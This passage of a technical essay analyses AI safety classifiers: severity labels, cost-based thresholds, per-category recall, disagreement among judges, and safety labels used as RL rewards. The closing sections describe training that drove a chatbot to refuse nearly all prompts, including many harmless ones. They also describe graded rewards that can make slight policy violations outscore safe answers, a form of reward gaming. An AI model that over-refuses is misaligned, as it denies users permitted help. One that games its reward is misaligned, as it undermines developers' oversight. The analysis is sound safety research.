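A filter must either block a text or let it through, but severity labels are still useful because that decision can depend on them. In a late collapse, the system estimates each text's severity and applies the operator's costs before reducing the result to a yes or no. In an early collapse, the dataset builder merges the severity levels before knowing any operator's costs. Posts A and B get different decisions under a late collapse and the same decision under an early one.

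A developer can also build the costs into training. Elkan shows how to rebalance the training data so that a threshold of 0.5 has the effect of a different threshold. To imitate a threshold of 0.01, the developer would keep one in every 99 safe examples. Weighting each unsafe example by its miss cost would let severity influence a binary classifier. But the developer needs severity labels to set the weights, and has to retrain the classifier whenever the costs change. Elkan recommends training on the data as it is and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities.

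The objection also assumes that a system has only two possible actions. In 2019, a doctored video made the US politician Nancy Pelosi appear drunk. Twitter left it up, YouTube removed it, and Facebook left it up but warned people who were about to share it. Goldman (2021), in *Content Moderation Remedies*, uses this case to criticise the "binary approach" of removing content or leaving it alone, and describes dozens of other remedies that internet services have used, including limits on a post's visibility. Princeton CITP's *Choosing Between Content Moderation Interventions* lists factors for choosing among remedies, including how bad the violation is and how confident the service is that it happened. A binary classifier's score estimates how likely a violation is, but not how bad it is.

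Chatbots can also take intermediate actions. Ding and colleagues use a prompt rubric that recommends a normal answer at levels 0 and 1, an answer with a warning at level 2, a refusal with a safe alternative at level 3 and a plain refusal at level 4. Some remedies depend on the category of harm instead. *Best Practices When Integrating Guardrails*, from Singapore's government technology agency (GovTech), suggests removing personal data from an answer rather than blocking the whole request, which requires knowing that personal data is the problem.

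Anthropic switches some flagged requests to a less capable model. After complaints that its Claude Fable 5 model did this silently for requests about developing advanced AI, the company told Fortune (2026) that users would see each switch to the older Opus 4.8. Switching models can justify a lower threshold because a wrongly flagged user still gets an answer. If a wrongful flag does 0.1 units of harm instead of 1, and a miss does 99, the threshold falls from 0.01 to about 0.001. This assumes the weaker model's answer does no harm. Low thresholds still affect harmless requests, though. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch, although the same question later got a normal response.

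Harm categories can also matter after a request is blocked. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company charges for a request blocked before any output if the classifier for biology, frontier model development or distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) flagged it, but not if another classifier did. Anthropic says that it charges to deter coordinated attacks, and that its false positive rates were lowest in these three categories as of September 2026. A single unsafe label wouldn't carry enough information to apply this policy.

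Human review is another intermediate action, and *Ranking Is Not Deciding* includes its cost in the calculation so that a system doesn't send everything to reviewers. Suppose a review costs 0.2, a false alarm costs 1 and the reviewer is always right. Review has the lowest expected cost when letting the text through and blocking it would each have an expected cost above 0.2. If missing an unsafe text costs 1, review is the best choice when the probability that the text is unsafe is between 0.2 and 0.8. If a miss costs 50, the range is 0.004 to 0.8.

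A team that reviews only scores between 0.2 and 0.8 would therefore never see a potentially severe text that scores 0.02. But for such texts, review helps most near that score, because letting the text through and blocking it would each have an expected cost of about 1.

An early binary label is good enough if all unsafe texts are about equally harmful to miss and the dataset's cut point matches the operator's policy. It can also work if more probable violations are reliably more severe, as in the cumulative ordinal model. The expected harm then rises with P(unsafe), so some threshold on P(unsafe) gives the right decisions, although the operator has to find it by testing. Severity also adds little to the decision if the operator would take the same action at every level. For instance, Google's filter for child sexual abuse material can't be adjusted, although customers can set thresholds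 for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content.

### FlexBench and FlexGuard

Ding and colleagues used FlexBench, which has five severity tiers and strict, moderate and loose labels, to test what happens when an operator's policy changes. They adapted each competing system to each policy by choosing new thresholds for guards with a binary verdict, choosing a new minimum level for guards with severity levels, and adding the policy's rubric to the prompt for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.

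The table compares these systems with FlexGuard, the team's own severity-scoring guard. The figures are F1, and the first row is what a system would score by flagging everything:

| System | Prompts: strict | Prompts: moderate | Prompts: loose | Worst on prompts | Worst on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 66.67 | 54.55 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.67 | 54.00 | 56.63 | 54.00 | 66.67 |
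| Qwen3Guard | 83.01 | 75.23 | 67.06 | 67.06 | 69.16 |
| BingoGuard | 81.83 | 72.53 | 68.31 | 68.31 | 74.80 |
| GPT-5 | 70.95 | 77.56 | 71.29 | 70.95 | 74.07 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 78.07 | 79.90 | 73.80 | 73.80 | 73.53 |
| FlexGuard, thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 | 80.63 | 83.60 | 76.63 | 76.63 | 75.81 |
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 83.99 | 83.08 | 78.26 | 78.26 | 75.81 |

FlexGuard is the most consistent system on prompts, with a worst result of 78.26, compared with 73.80 for Doubao-1.8, the next best. On responses it leads BingoGuard by only one point. The paper's text reports a 9.64% lead over GPT-5 on responses, but the published averages of 80.29 and 77.43 give 3.7%. On average, the preset thresholds do nearly as well as the tuned ones, which is useful for an operator without validation data.

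On prompts, fewer items are unsafe under the loose policy, which by itself would lower an F1 of 84 to about 72. FlexGuard's F1 falls only from 84 to 78. Qwen3Guard's falls from slightly below 84 to 67, a little more than the change in the mix would explain. But loosening the policy doesn't always lower a binary guard's score, because the guard does best when the policy is close to the boundary it learned. On responses, Qwen3Guard scores higher under the loose policy (79.52) than under the strict one (69.16).

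Badly chosen thresholds also lowered some competitors' scores. On prompts under the moderate policy, BingoGuard scores 79.07 with its default verdict and 72.53 after tuning. Tuning also lowered WildGuard's score on responses under the same policy by 23 points. FlexGuard still has the best worst-case score if the higher of each competitor's default and tuned scores is used for every policy.

FlexGuard was also trained on a rubric much like the benchmark's, which gave it an advantage. That advantage mostly disappears on public benchmarks with their original binary labels. On prompts, FlexGuard averages 84.02, level with Qwen3Guard in loose mode and just behind BingoGuard at 84.36. On responses, it averages 88.32, compared with 87.59 for Qwen3Guard in loose mode. Severity scores therefore seem to help mainly when the cut point changes.

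A continuous score alone does not give this benefit. The guard that Ding and colleagues trained on random scores had a worst F1 on prompts of 51.87, below the 59.49 for plain binary training, while training on adjusted severity scores raised it to 72.33. The complete method, which adds reinforcement learning, reached 78.26. The worst F1 was only 59.57 when the reward covered naming the right category but not giving an accurate severity score. The row for unadjusted severity scores contains an error, since its average on prompts (66.96) is lower than its worst case (73.14).

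FlexGuard's score is also not an expected cost. Its rubric for prompts adds points for clear intent and deducts points for vague wording, so it mixes severity with certainty. Even a pure average of severity levels can mislead. A text that is certainly level 2 has the same average as one that is equally likely to be level 0 or level 4. If a miss costs 0 at level 0, 3 at level 2 and 50 at level 4, the expected costs of missing these two texts are 3 and 25. To apply its own costs, an operator needs the probability of each level.

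### False alarms from many categories

Separate checks for each category can produce a lot of false alarms. Suppose a system has 14 checks and blocks a text if any of them flags it. If each check wrongly flags 1% of safe content and their errors are independent, the system blocks

1 − 0.99¹⁴ = 13%

of all safe content. On a service with a million safe messages a day, that is about 131,000 messages. Keeping the total at 1% would require each check to wrongly flag no more than about 0.07%. A binary guard avoids this problem because it makes only one decision.

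Real checks often make mistakes on the same texts, which lowers the total. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measures how often a chatbot fails to answer 100 harmless prompts under different defences against jailbreaks. The rate is 26% with a guard model and the same with a probe that reads the chatbot's internal activity. Both rates include the 8% of prompts that the chatbot refuses with no defence. If all the failures were independent, using both defences would leave 45% of the prompts unanswered. If only the additional failures are independent, the total is about 41%.

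Adding up expected costs across categories is better than blocking a text only when a single category crosses its threshold. Suppose a text has an independent 0.3 chance of a violation in each of three categories, and that missing a violation costs 1, as does blocking a safe text. Every category is below its threshold of 0.5, so separate checks would let the text through. But the expected cost of letting it through is 0.9, while the expected cost of blocking it is only 0.34, the chance that it is safe in all three categories.

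This method needs very accurate probabilities when misses have a high cost. If a miss costs 99 in each of 14 categories, and the guard overestimates every probability by 0.001, the errors add about 1.4 to the expected cost of every text. That is more than the cost of a false alarm, so the system would block every text.

### Thresholds for rare categories

Operators who can't agree on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on validation data, as Ding and colleagues did. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that for calibrated probabilities this threshold is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. A classifier with a best F1 of 0.8 gets a threshold of 0.4, which treats a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If the best F1 is only 0.2, the threshold is 0.1, which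 treats a miss as 9 times as bad. The relative weight of a miss therefore depends on the classifier's performance rather than the severity of the harm.

A classifier that can't distinguish positive from negative examples at all gets its highest expected F1 by flagging everything. Lipton and colleagues saw something close to this when they tuned a system that labels medical articles from a set of 26,853 subjects to maximise macro-F1, which gives every label equal weight. The system performed well overall, but it assigned a few very rare labels, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. A rare harm category with a poor detector could cause the same problem in a moderation system, and the problem might not show in the average score.

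Tuning on too little data can produce the opposite error, a threshold that flags almost nothing. Lipton and colleagues show that, for an uninformative classifier, such a threshold can look best by luck when there are fewer than about (1 − *b*) / *b*² validation examples, where *b* is the share that are positive. If a harm appears in one text in 1,000, that is about a million examples. A useful classifier should need fewer, but the calculation shows how unreliable F1 is for rare categories.

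Lewis, Yang and colleagues (2004) had to set thresholds for hundreds of categories of Reuters news stories, many of them rare. If a category's tuned threshold gave an F1 below a set minimum, they replaced the threshold with the score of the highest-ranked validation document. This is sensible for news, where a missing label does little harm. In a safety system, it would give the rarest categories a threshold that few texts could reach, even if those categories were the most dangerous.

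FlexBench's 2,000 responses include 38 in the sexual content category and only five in the jailbreak category. A guard that misses 45% of jailbreak responses would still have a 5% chance of catching all five, so a perfect result on these examples would be weak evidence of good recall.

The cost rule avoids tuning a threshold on a handful of unsafe examples, but it still needs accurate probabilities near the threshold. Checking whether texts scored at 0.01 are really unsafe 1% of the time, to within half a percentage point, takes about 1,500 labelled texts with scores close to that value. An operator without that much data could instead cap the false alarm rate by choosing the threshold at which the category's check flags, say, 0.1% of safe texts. Safe texts are plentiful, so this rate is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how many unsafe texts the check misses. The operator could also tune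 one threshold for several related categories in which misses are about equally harmful, such as chemical and biological weapons. Keeping their labels separate would allow each category to get its own threshold once there are enough examples.

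## Errors concentrated in particular harm categories

A guard can fail almost completely on a rare category with little effect on its overall score. Suppose a test set contains 950 examples of hate speech and 50 sets of weapons instructions, all unsafe, and a guard catches 96% of the hate speech and 20% of the weapons instructions. It catches 912 + 10 = 922 of the 1,000 texts, an overall recall of 92.2%. A later version that caught 922 hate speech texts (97%) and no weapons instructions would have the same overall recall.

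### Micro and macro averages

The 92.2% is a micro average, which pools all the texts, so each category counts in proportion to its size. A macro average weights every category equally. Macro-averaged recall falls from (96% + 20%) / 2 = 58% for the first version to 48.5% for the later one, which reflects the loss of the weapons category.

F1 has the same two versions. Micro F1 adds up the hits, misses and false alarms from all categories before applying the formula, while macro F1 applies the formula to each category and takes the mean. On a safe/unsafe task, however, "macro F1" usually means the average of the F1 for "safe" and the F1 for "unsafe", which doesn't measure performance on each harm category. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) uses the term this way when comparing its small guard models with larger ones on binary verdicts.

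When harm categories are weighted equally, a small one can move the whole average. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tests Arabic language models on 8,270 harmful prompts, each in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. It reports the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that draw an unsafe response. In Moroccan Arabic, ALLaM 2's macro average, which gives each of the 11 categories equal weight, is 8.3%. Judging by the published percentages, it drops to about 5.1% without intellectual property, a category with only 166 prompts.

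A rate pooled across harm categories can hide a much higher rate in one of them. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 gives unsafe responses to 1.4% of all prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and to at most 3.6% in any regional variety of Arabic. On intellectual property prompts, its rate is 3.0% in Modern Standard Arabic and between 17.5% and 33.1% in the regional varieties.

Breaking down a binary guard's errors by harm category usually gives recall for each category but not precision, because false alarms are safe texts, which belong to no harm category. Measuring precision by category requires either topic labels on the safe texts or a guard that outputs a category with each flag.

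### Hidden stratification

Nobody can calculate the 20% recall for weapons instructions if the test set has only binary labels. Medical imaging researchers call it hidden stratification when a classifier does well on a broad label but fails on a subgroup that the label doesn't distinguish. A "lung cancer" label, for example, covers both solid and subsolid tumours, which look different on a scan. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found performance gaps of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups.

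According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, errors are concentrated mainly in rare subgroups, but they can also be concentrated in subgroups with unreliable labels or subtle features. Safety data have all three kinds of subgroup. Weapons instructions are rare, annotators disagree about harm in counselling, and a request for help with fraud can look like an ordinary business question.

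Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used three methods to find errors concentrated in particular subgroups. They added the missing subgroup labels to the test data (schema completion), examined the classifier's mistakes for patterns (error auditing), and used techniques such as clustering to find groups with unusually many errors (algorithmic measurement). Only the first method requires someone to list the subgroups in advance, so the other two can find failures in categories that a harm taxonomy leaves out.

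### Harms missing from the policy or the training data

Some guards fail on a category because their policy doesn't include it. Choi and colleagues tested guards on prompts about finance, medicine and law, many of which sound harmless to a layperson. One asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding it could mislead investors. The table shows F1 on these prompts, with each guard's average on six public prompt benchmarks for comparison:

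| Guard | Finance | Medicine | Law | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 36.7 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 6.0 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 48.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 2.4 | 38.5 | 11.8 | 68.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 78.9 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| ExpGuard | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 85.7 |

None of Azure's four categories covers fraud or professional advice, and OpenAI's service has no category for misinformation. Their low scores on financial deception are therefore unsurprising and don't show that either service applies its own policy badly. ShieldGemma is a better example of how an average can hide poor performance in one category, because it scored 68.4 on public benchmarks but 2.4 on finance.

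Category scores also show how a guard changes between versions. *Poly-Guard* tested four generations of Llama Guard on 23 risk categories from Instagram's rules. Average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for Llama Guard 4, and F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. Between Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, F1 for hate speech fell slightly, from 0.777 to 0.734. On examples based on the EU's data protection law, F1 fell much further, from 0.644 for Llama Guard 2 to 0.060 for Llama Guard 4. An operator that upgraded because of the Instagram average could lose most of its protection against privacy violations.

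A guard can do poorly on one harm category because it saw too few training examples or because it learned a policy that permits the content. Across all 19 guards in *Poly-Guard*, average F1 on the Instagram rules was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. *Poly-Guard* suggests that developers have underrepresented some risks, but low scores alone can't distinguish between the two causes. That requires reading the policy and counting the training examples.

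### Trigger words and educational framing

Even when a policy covers a category, a grader can react to its vocabulary rather than to the harm. Hu and colleagues examined every error their GPT-5 grader made on model responses. It rated each category separately, so even its false alarms have a category. Recall and precision in this table follow from the published counts:

| Category | Harmful responses | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
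|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 37 | 19 | 49 | 49% | 27% |
| Sexual content | 58 | 34 | 23 | 41% | 51% |
| Violence | 33 | 12 | 118 | 64% | 15% |
| Self-harm | 18 | 11 | 43 | 39% | 14% |
| All | 146 | 76 | 233 | 48% | 23% |

The grader made 329 errors, including 20 in which it recognised the harm but chose the wrong severity level. Violence accounts for half of the false alarms. Sexual content accounts for the most misses, mainly because it has the largest number of harmful responses, and recall is slightly lower for self-harm than for sexual content. Recall ranges from 39% to 64% across categories, but this variation is not visible in overall or macro-averaged recall, which are both 48%.

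Two language models then assigned each error to one of seven patterns, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on 81% of the errors, with a kappa of 0.69. The models attributed 143 errors to trigger words. All 143 were false alarms on safe text that mentioned something close to a harm, such as a refusal or advice for someone in crisis. Another 155 errors involved educational, medical, historical, fictional or similar framing. These patterns describe the errors but don't prove what caused them.

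Educational framing led to mistakes in both directions, with 89 false alarms and 63 misses. A rule that treats educational text as safe would fix some errors and add others. In one case, a user said only that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument, and the model explained how it crushed fingers and broke bones. Human annotators rated the explanation as medium-severity violence. A history teacher might well disagree, so some of the grader's apparent errors may come from where the rubric sets its threshold.

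The concentration of false alarms in violence is partly specific to GPT-5. With the same instructions, DeepSeek V3.1 raised only about 23 false alarms for violence and about 35 for hate, although it also caught fewer harmful responses overall. When one safe and one unsafe example were added to GPT-5's instructions, it raised between about 79 and 148 false alarms for violence, depending on the examples. A breakdown by category therefore applies only to the grader and instructions used, and an operator has to repeat it after changing either.

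Surface features can also make a guard look better than it is. Choi and colleagues disguised their specialised prompts with jailbreak techniques and found that some guards, including Llama Guard 3, then flagged more of them. They suspect that these guards detected the form of the attack after failing to detect the financial or medical harm in the original prompts. If so, a high detection rate on jailbreaks doesn't show that a guard can detect harm in those subjects.

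### Disagreement over unsafe advice

Judges can also set different thresholds for calling a response unsafe, and how much they differ depends on the category. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models judge responses to 356 queries. Of these, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. The other 56 concerned violence, extremism, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o mini wrote all the responses, and Google Translate put each query and response into five more languages.

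The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response. The table gives their agreement in English as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, with raw agreement in brackets:

| Question | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Is it a refusal? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
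| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

The judges agreed no better than chance on whether advice was safe, even though their raw agreement was 74%. For example, if five judges call every response safe and a sixth calls every response unsafe, two-thirds of the pairs of judges agree, but alpha is about −0.2. The actual results were similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe because it held that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, while most of the other judges generally accepted the advice. Binary verdicts would make this difference in policy look like random error.

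The judges agreed more on violence, but GPT-4o mini refused many of those queries or answered with standard disclaimers, so the judges often had only to recognise that a refusal is safe. They might agree less about responses that described violence. The study also has no reference labels, so it can't show which judges are right when they disagree.

Some responses are harmful because of what they leave out. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, often failed to detect that a response lacked a warning, such as a one-sentence prediction of someone's credit score. In one case, it labelled a Hindi translation unsafe because it had no warning but labelled the English original safe. Categories that are hard to judge can also be left out of an evaluation altogether. Abdelnasser and colleagues dropped specialised advice from their Arabic benchmark because they couldn't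 rely on automated guards to check for disclaimers.

A majority vote doesn't solve the problem if most of the judges share a weakness. In *SalamahBench*, Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught 89.0% of the responses that people had labelled unsafe. A majority vote of Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and a third guard caught only 28.5%, because the two weaker guards usually outvoted Qwen3Guard.

### How far to trust category labels

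Splitting results by category leaves little data in each. The human-labelled part of *SalamahBench* has 120 responses per category, of which 33 to 69 are unsafe. Llama Guard 4 caught 2 of the 42 unsafe responses to hate prompts (4.8%) and 29 of the 69 to intellectual property prompts (42.0%). The 95% confidence intervals are 1.3–15.8% and 31.1–53.8%, so that gap is almost certainly real. The smaller gap between its recall for violent crimes (20.0%) and for privacy (12.2%) could easily be due to chance.

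Even these intervals don't account for bias in the sample. Abdelnasser and colleagues drew about half of it from responses that at least one guard had flagged, though these are a small minority of the full data. The sample therefore contains too few of the unsafe responses that every guard missed, and recall is probably lower in the full data than in the sample for all three guards.

When a category contains few prompts, a small change can look large. ALLaM 2's attack success rate for suicide and self-harm doubled from 3.6% in Modern Standard Arabic to 7.3% in Syrian Arabic, a difference of four prompts.

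Combining datasets adds another problem because their taxonomies often don't match. *SalamahBench* maps its sources to a common set of hazard categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium. One source, X-Safety, mixes types of harm with styles of attack, and 10 of its 14 categories ended up under "Others". Another, RTP-LX, scores each text on several harms, but the mapping keeps only the highest. A third, LinguaSafe, has severity levels, which *SalamahBench* discards because its evaluation is binary.

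Definitions can also overlap within a single taxonomy. Abdelnasser and colleagues needed a second round of classification to separate sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation and sexual content. Hu and colleagues used four broad categories, and overlap accounts for only four of the 329 errors. A finer taxonomy can direct an operator to a more specific problem, but it also creates more boundaries between categories where annotators and guards can make mistakes.

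Guards are often much better at detecting harm than at naming it. The largest Opir model averages a macro F1 of 0.80 on 12 binary tasks and an accuracy of 0.54 on 17 category tasks. Several datasets appear in both:

| Dataset | Safe or unsafe (macro F1) | Category (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard prompts | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Aegis | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.87 | 0.48 |
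| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 0.61 | 0.48 |

The two columns use different measures, and choosing among many categories is harder than choosing between two labels, so the size of the gap means little. The low category scores still matter, because setting a lower threshold for weapons than for profanity gives an operator no protection if the guard labels weapons instructions as profanity. Opir did best on WildGuard prompts, perhaps because its training data included part of WildGuard's training set. Its category accuracy on HarmBench responses was only 0.27.

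Some of these mistakes come from the taxonomy rather than the model. Opir's taxonomy has 996 labels, including some for harmless discussion of sensitive subjects. On OR-Bench's main set, which tests whether guards reject harmless prompts, Opir scored 0.50 and the similarly small GLiGuard scored 0.73. Stepanov and Smechov attribute the gap to prompts that Opir assigned to broad harmless categories that don't match OR-Bench's categories.

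### Which errors category labels help to repair

Category labels are most useful when a guard lacks examples, because developers can use them to decide what to collect. Choi and colleagues gathered 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law and used them to generate most of ExpGuard's specialised training data. Retraining without the 19,907 specialised examples lowered F1 on their test prompts from 93.3 to 85.3. ExpGuard learns only a safe/unsafe label, so it benefited from data chosen by domain without having to predict the domain.

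For responses, removing the same examples lowered F1 only from 92.7 to 92.0. The reduced version still scored far above WildGuard's 77.4, so something other than the specialised data must explain most of that lead. The gain on prompts may be smaller in practice, because the test prompts came from the same generation process as the training prompts.

A developer who can't collect more examples could give the existing ones more weight. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, describes GroupDRO as the standard method for improving a classifier's worst group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss across all examples, and the 50 weapons texts are only 5% of the unsafe ones. GroupDRO minimises the loss of the worst-performing group, so the weapons texts would dominate training until the guard handled them about as well as hate speech. This requires group labels on the training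 data. Other methods, which need fewer labels, look for examples that are difficult for the classifier. Yin and colleagues did something similar when they added responses that BingoGuard's first version had missed. But extra weight can't add kinds of weapons instructions that are missing from the 50 texts.

Category labels show where false alarms are concentrated but do little to reduce them. Knowing that half of them concern violence doesn't help a guard tell a historical account from a threat. Training on more violent text could even make the problem worse by strengthening the link between violent words and the unsafe label. The guard needs safe examples that use the same vocabulary. *Poly-Guard* generates them by rewriting unsafe examples to comply with the rule while keeping the topic, and Opir's training data include counterspeech and defensive cybersecurity. Neither project reports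 how much these examples reduce false alarms in each category.

When judges disagree about whether advice is safe, the operator first needs to decide on a policy. If Claude Haiku rejects nearly all financial advice and another judge accepts it, collecting more labels from either one will only reproduce that judge's policy. Category labels let the operator find the disputed responses and write a rule for them, such as requiring investment advice to mention the risk of loss. The operator can also use the labels to send a question about haircuts (reductions in the value assigned to collateral) to someone who has worked in a bank, but only if the guard classifies the question as financial.

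## What a language model learns when the safety label is its reward

When developers use safety labels as rewards, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model learns nothing from differences that don't affect the score.

### What a reward of one or zero leaves out

Suppose the reward is 1 for a response labelled safe and 0 for one labelled unsafe. A refusal and a careful answer that helps the user both get 1, while full bomb-making instructions and a joke that barely breaks the rules both get 0.

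In practice, refusals and useful safe answers earn different average rewards because guards make mistakes. If a guard wrongly flags 3% of useful safe answers but only 0.1% of refusals, the answers earn 0.97 on average and the refusals earn 0.999. Nothing in the reward offsets this small gap, so the model can keep raising its average by refusing more often.

A binary reward gives slight and grave violations the same score, so training can fail to steer a model away from the grave ones. Many training methods compare responses to the same prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for example, subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each response. Suppose a model answers a request for bomb-making instructions eight times, four times with full instructions and four times with a general description, and the judge labels all eight unsafe. With a binary reward, every response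 gets 0, the average is 0, and the model learns nothing from them. If the general descriptions got 0.6 instead, the average would be 0.3, and training would push the model away from full instructions. With the binary reward, the model can't learn from this prompt until it happens to write a response that the judge labels safe.

### Qwen's guard-only and hybrid rewards

Qwen tested a binary reward on Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot that can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first ("thinking"). The training prompts were all harmful requests, some written as jailbreaks. The team first had the chatbot answer each prompt eight times and dropped the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. Such prompts provide little or no training signal under a binary reward, but dropping them also removed the requests that the chatbot answered unsafely every time.

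The guard-only reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. "Controversial" counted as not safe. The hybrid reward was a helpfulness score from a separate model, capped at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe responses.

The table shows the results without thinking. To avoid rewarding the chatbot for fooling its own judge, the team measured safety with two other models, WildGuard and the much larger Qwen3-235B. All figures are percentages:

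| Model | Safe, according to WildGuard | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals | Wins on Arena-Hard (general quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Guard-only reward | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Hybrid reward | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 |

With the guard-only reward, the chatbot became almost perfectly safe by refusing almost everything. Most of those refusals were appropriate, since 2,000 of the 2,210 test prompts were harmful. But if the refusal rate covers the whole test set, the chatbot refused about 2,135 prompts, including at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones, or 64%.

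The hybrid reward prevented this collapse without grading severity. It caps the reward for both a mild insult and a nerve gas recipe at −10. The improvement came from adding helpfulness to the reward and penalizing refusals separately, so the experiment supports balancing safety against other goals but provides no evidence about grading severity.

The flat penalty also determines how much risk the chatbot should take. Suppose a useful answer earns 0 if the guard labels it safe and −10 if the guard labels it unsafe, while a refusal earns −5. If the probability of an unsafe label is *q*, the answer's expected reward is −10*q*, which is better than refusing whenever *q* is below 0.5. That threshold may be reasonable for a question about swearing, but it is far too permissive for one about nerve gas.

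Of the two safety judges, WildGuard labels 1.9% of the hybrid model's responses unsafe and Qwen3-235B labels 13.5% unsafe. Many of the responses they label differently could be mild violations, since WildGuard caught only half of the level 2 responses in BingoGuardTest, but the published rates don't show whether they are.

### OpenAI's safe-completion training

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier models, such as o3, learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 gave full technical details when asked in neutral terms how to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information.

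Safe-completion training starts by teaching the model three ways to respond. It can answer in full, give only general information that stays within the safety policy, or refuse while explaining why and suggesting alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal. A response that follows the policy has *s* = 1, a severe or definite violation has *s* = 0, and borderline, low-severity violations fall in between.

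The next table applies three rewards to four possible answers to a question about how thieves steal cars. The scores for *h* and *s* are invented. The binary label is 1 only if the response breaks no rule:

| Response | *h* | *s* | Binary label alone | *h* × binary label | *h* × *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Broad overview, with advice on protecting a car | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
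| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Full instructions for stealing a car | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the binary label by helpfulness is enough to distinguish the overview from the bare refusal, but distinguishing the slightly excessive overview from the full instructions requires the graded safety score.

The graded score also creates a risk. The slightly excessive overview earns 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, nearly three times as much as the bare refusal at 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. A model that hasn't learned to write the safe overview would therefore earn more by breaking the policy slightly than by refusing. In general, a violation earns more than a safe response when

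*s* > *h* of the safe response / *h* of the violation

The limit is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 when the alternative is the bare refusal, so an equally helpful violation with a safety score above 0.25 would receive a higher reward. The limit rises to 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 when the alternative is the safe overview. Rewarding indirect helpfulness therefore makes violations less attractive, because it raises the reward for the safe alternative.

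Developers could also make the penalty steeper. Raising *s* to the fourth power would lower the reward for the slight violation to 0.8 × 0.7⁴ = 0.19, just below the bare refusal but still above the full instructions. They could instead reward each safe response with its helpfulness score and give each violation a negative reward that becomes more negative with severity. No violation could then get a higher reward than a safe response, and mild violations would still be penalized less than grave ones.

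OpenAI's definition of *s* limits the risk by reserving intermediate scores for slight or borderline cases, but it also mixes severity with certainty. A definite violation of moderate severity can receive the same 0 as instructions for a biological weapon, so the reward doesn't distinguish them.

### Results of safe-completion training

Yuan and colleagues compared two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one given refusal training and the other safe-completion training. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the other training data the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways.

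In the main test, a reasoning model graded four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In the matched experiment, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts, which could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Safety changed little on benign and malicious prompts, but helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this helpfulness gain follows from the scale, which gives a bare refusal a 1 and a response with safety education a 2. The helpfulness averages include only responses that the grader considered safe.

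On malicious prompts about illegal activity, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal model, which fits the risk in the worked example. Yuan and colleagues believe the additional failures were probably less severe.

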